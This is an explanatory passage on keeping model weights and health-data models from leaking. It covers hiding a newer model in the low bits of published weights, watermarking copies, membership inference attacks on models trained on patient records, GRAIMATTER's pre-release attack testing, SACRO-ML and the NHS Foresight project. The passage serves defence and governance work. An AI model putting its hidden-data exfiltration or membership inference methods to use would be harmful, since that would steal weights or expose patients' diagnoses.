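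A matching hash, like a valid signature, does not rule out hidden data. Suppose the company publishes an older model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. A thief could store other data in the least significant bit of each parameter, probably with little effect on the model's behavior. Those trillion bits, or 125 GB, could hold a copy of a newer model of the same size, compressed 16-fold. The company can remove this hiding place by rounding every parameter to fewer bits inside the enclave just before export. It would then test and hash the rounded version. As with re-encoded pictures, some hidden data could still survive.

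The company can also mark each copy of the weights. If a copy leaked, the mark could show which facility or customer had lost it, though it would not bring the weights back. Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit code across one layer of a model to record when and where the copy was made. They could still read the code after training the model further, but did not test whether someone could remove it deliberately.

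### Models trained on health records

Hospitals and health researchers face a related problem. A *trusted research environment* is a secure computer system where approved researchers can analyse sensitive records, such as patients' medical histories, but not remove them. They may export their findings once trained staff have checked that these don't identify anyone. A table showing that one person over 90 in a small town has a rare disease would fail the check, so many environments ban counts below a set minimum.

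Those rules work for tables and charts, but not for a trained model. Some models contain patients' records. A *nearest-neighbour* model, for example, predicts an outcome for a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to keep those data. Other models store only weights, but may still reveal who was in the training data through a *membership inference* attack. The attacker gives the model what they know about a person and looks at how confident the prediction is, because models are often more confident about records they trained on. If everyone in the training data had HIV, finding out that someone was among them would reveal their diagnosis.

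In 2022 GRAIMATTER, a British research project led from the University of Dundee, published draft recommendations for releasing such models. It found that trusted research environments lacked mature procedures for this. Its main technical recommendation was to attack a model before releasing it. Staff can run a membership inference attack on records that were in the training data and on similar records that were not. If the attack distinguishes the two sets no better than chance, that is some evidence that the model is safe to release. But a good average can hide a few unusual patients whom the attack identifies easily, so staff also need to look at the worst cases.

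GRAIMATTER also recommended training for staff and researchers, and legal agreements that bind whoever receives a model. If a model was too risky to release, outsiders could instead query it inside the environment, with controls on what they could ask.

The project's tools have since become SACRO-ML, a free software package that runs several of these attacks and reports the results. A companion package checks ordinary tables and statistics. The software handles the repetitive tests, but a person still decides what to release. Passing the tests shows only that the known attacks failed, and someone may invent a better one after the model has left the environment.

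Other projects avoid that risk by keeping the model inside. Researchers trained Foresight, a model that predicts medical events, on records from about 57 million people in England, after removing direct identifiers. They kept both the records and the model in NHS England's secure data environment. NHS England still paused the project in 2025, after doctors' representatives questioned whether the permission to use GP records for Covid-19 research covered training a model like this. The dispute was about how the records were used inside the environment, which controls on what leaves it do not address.
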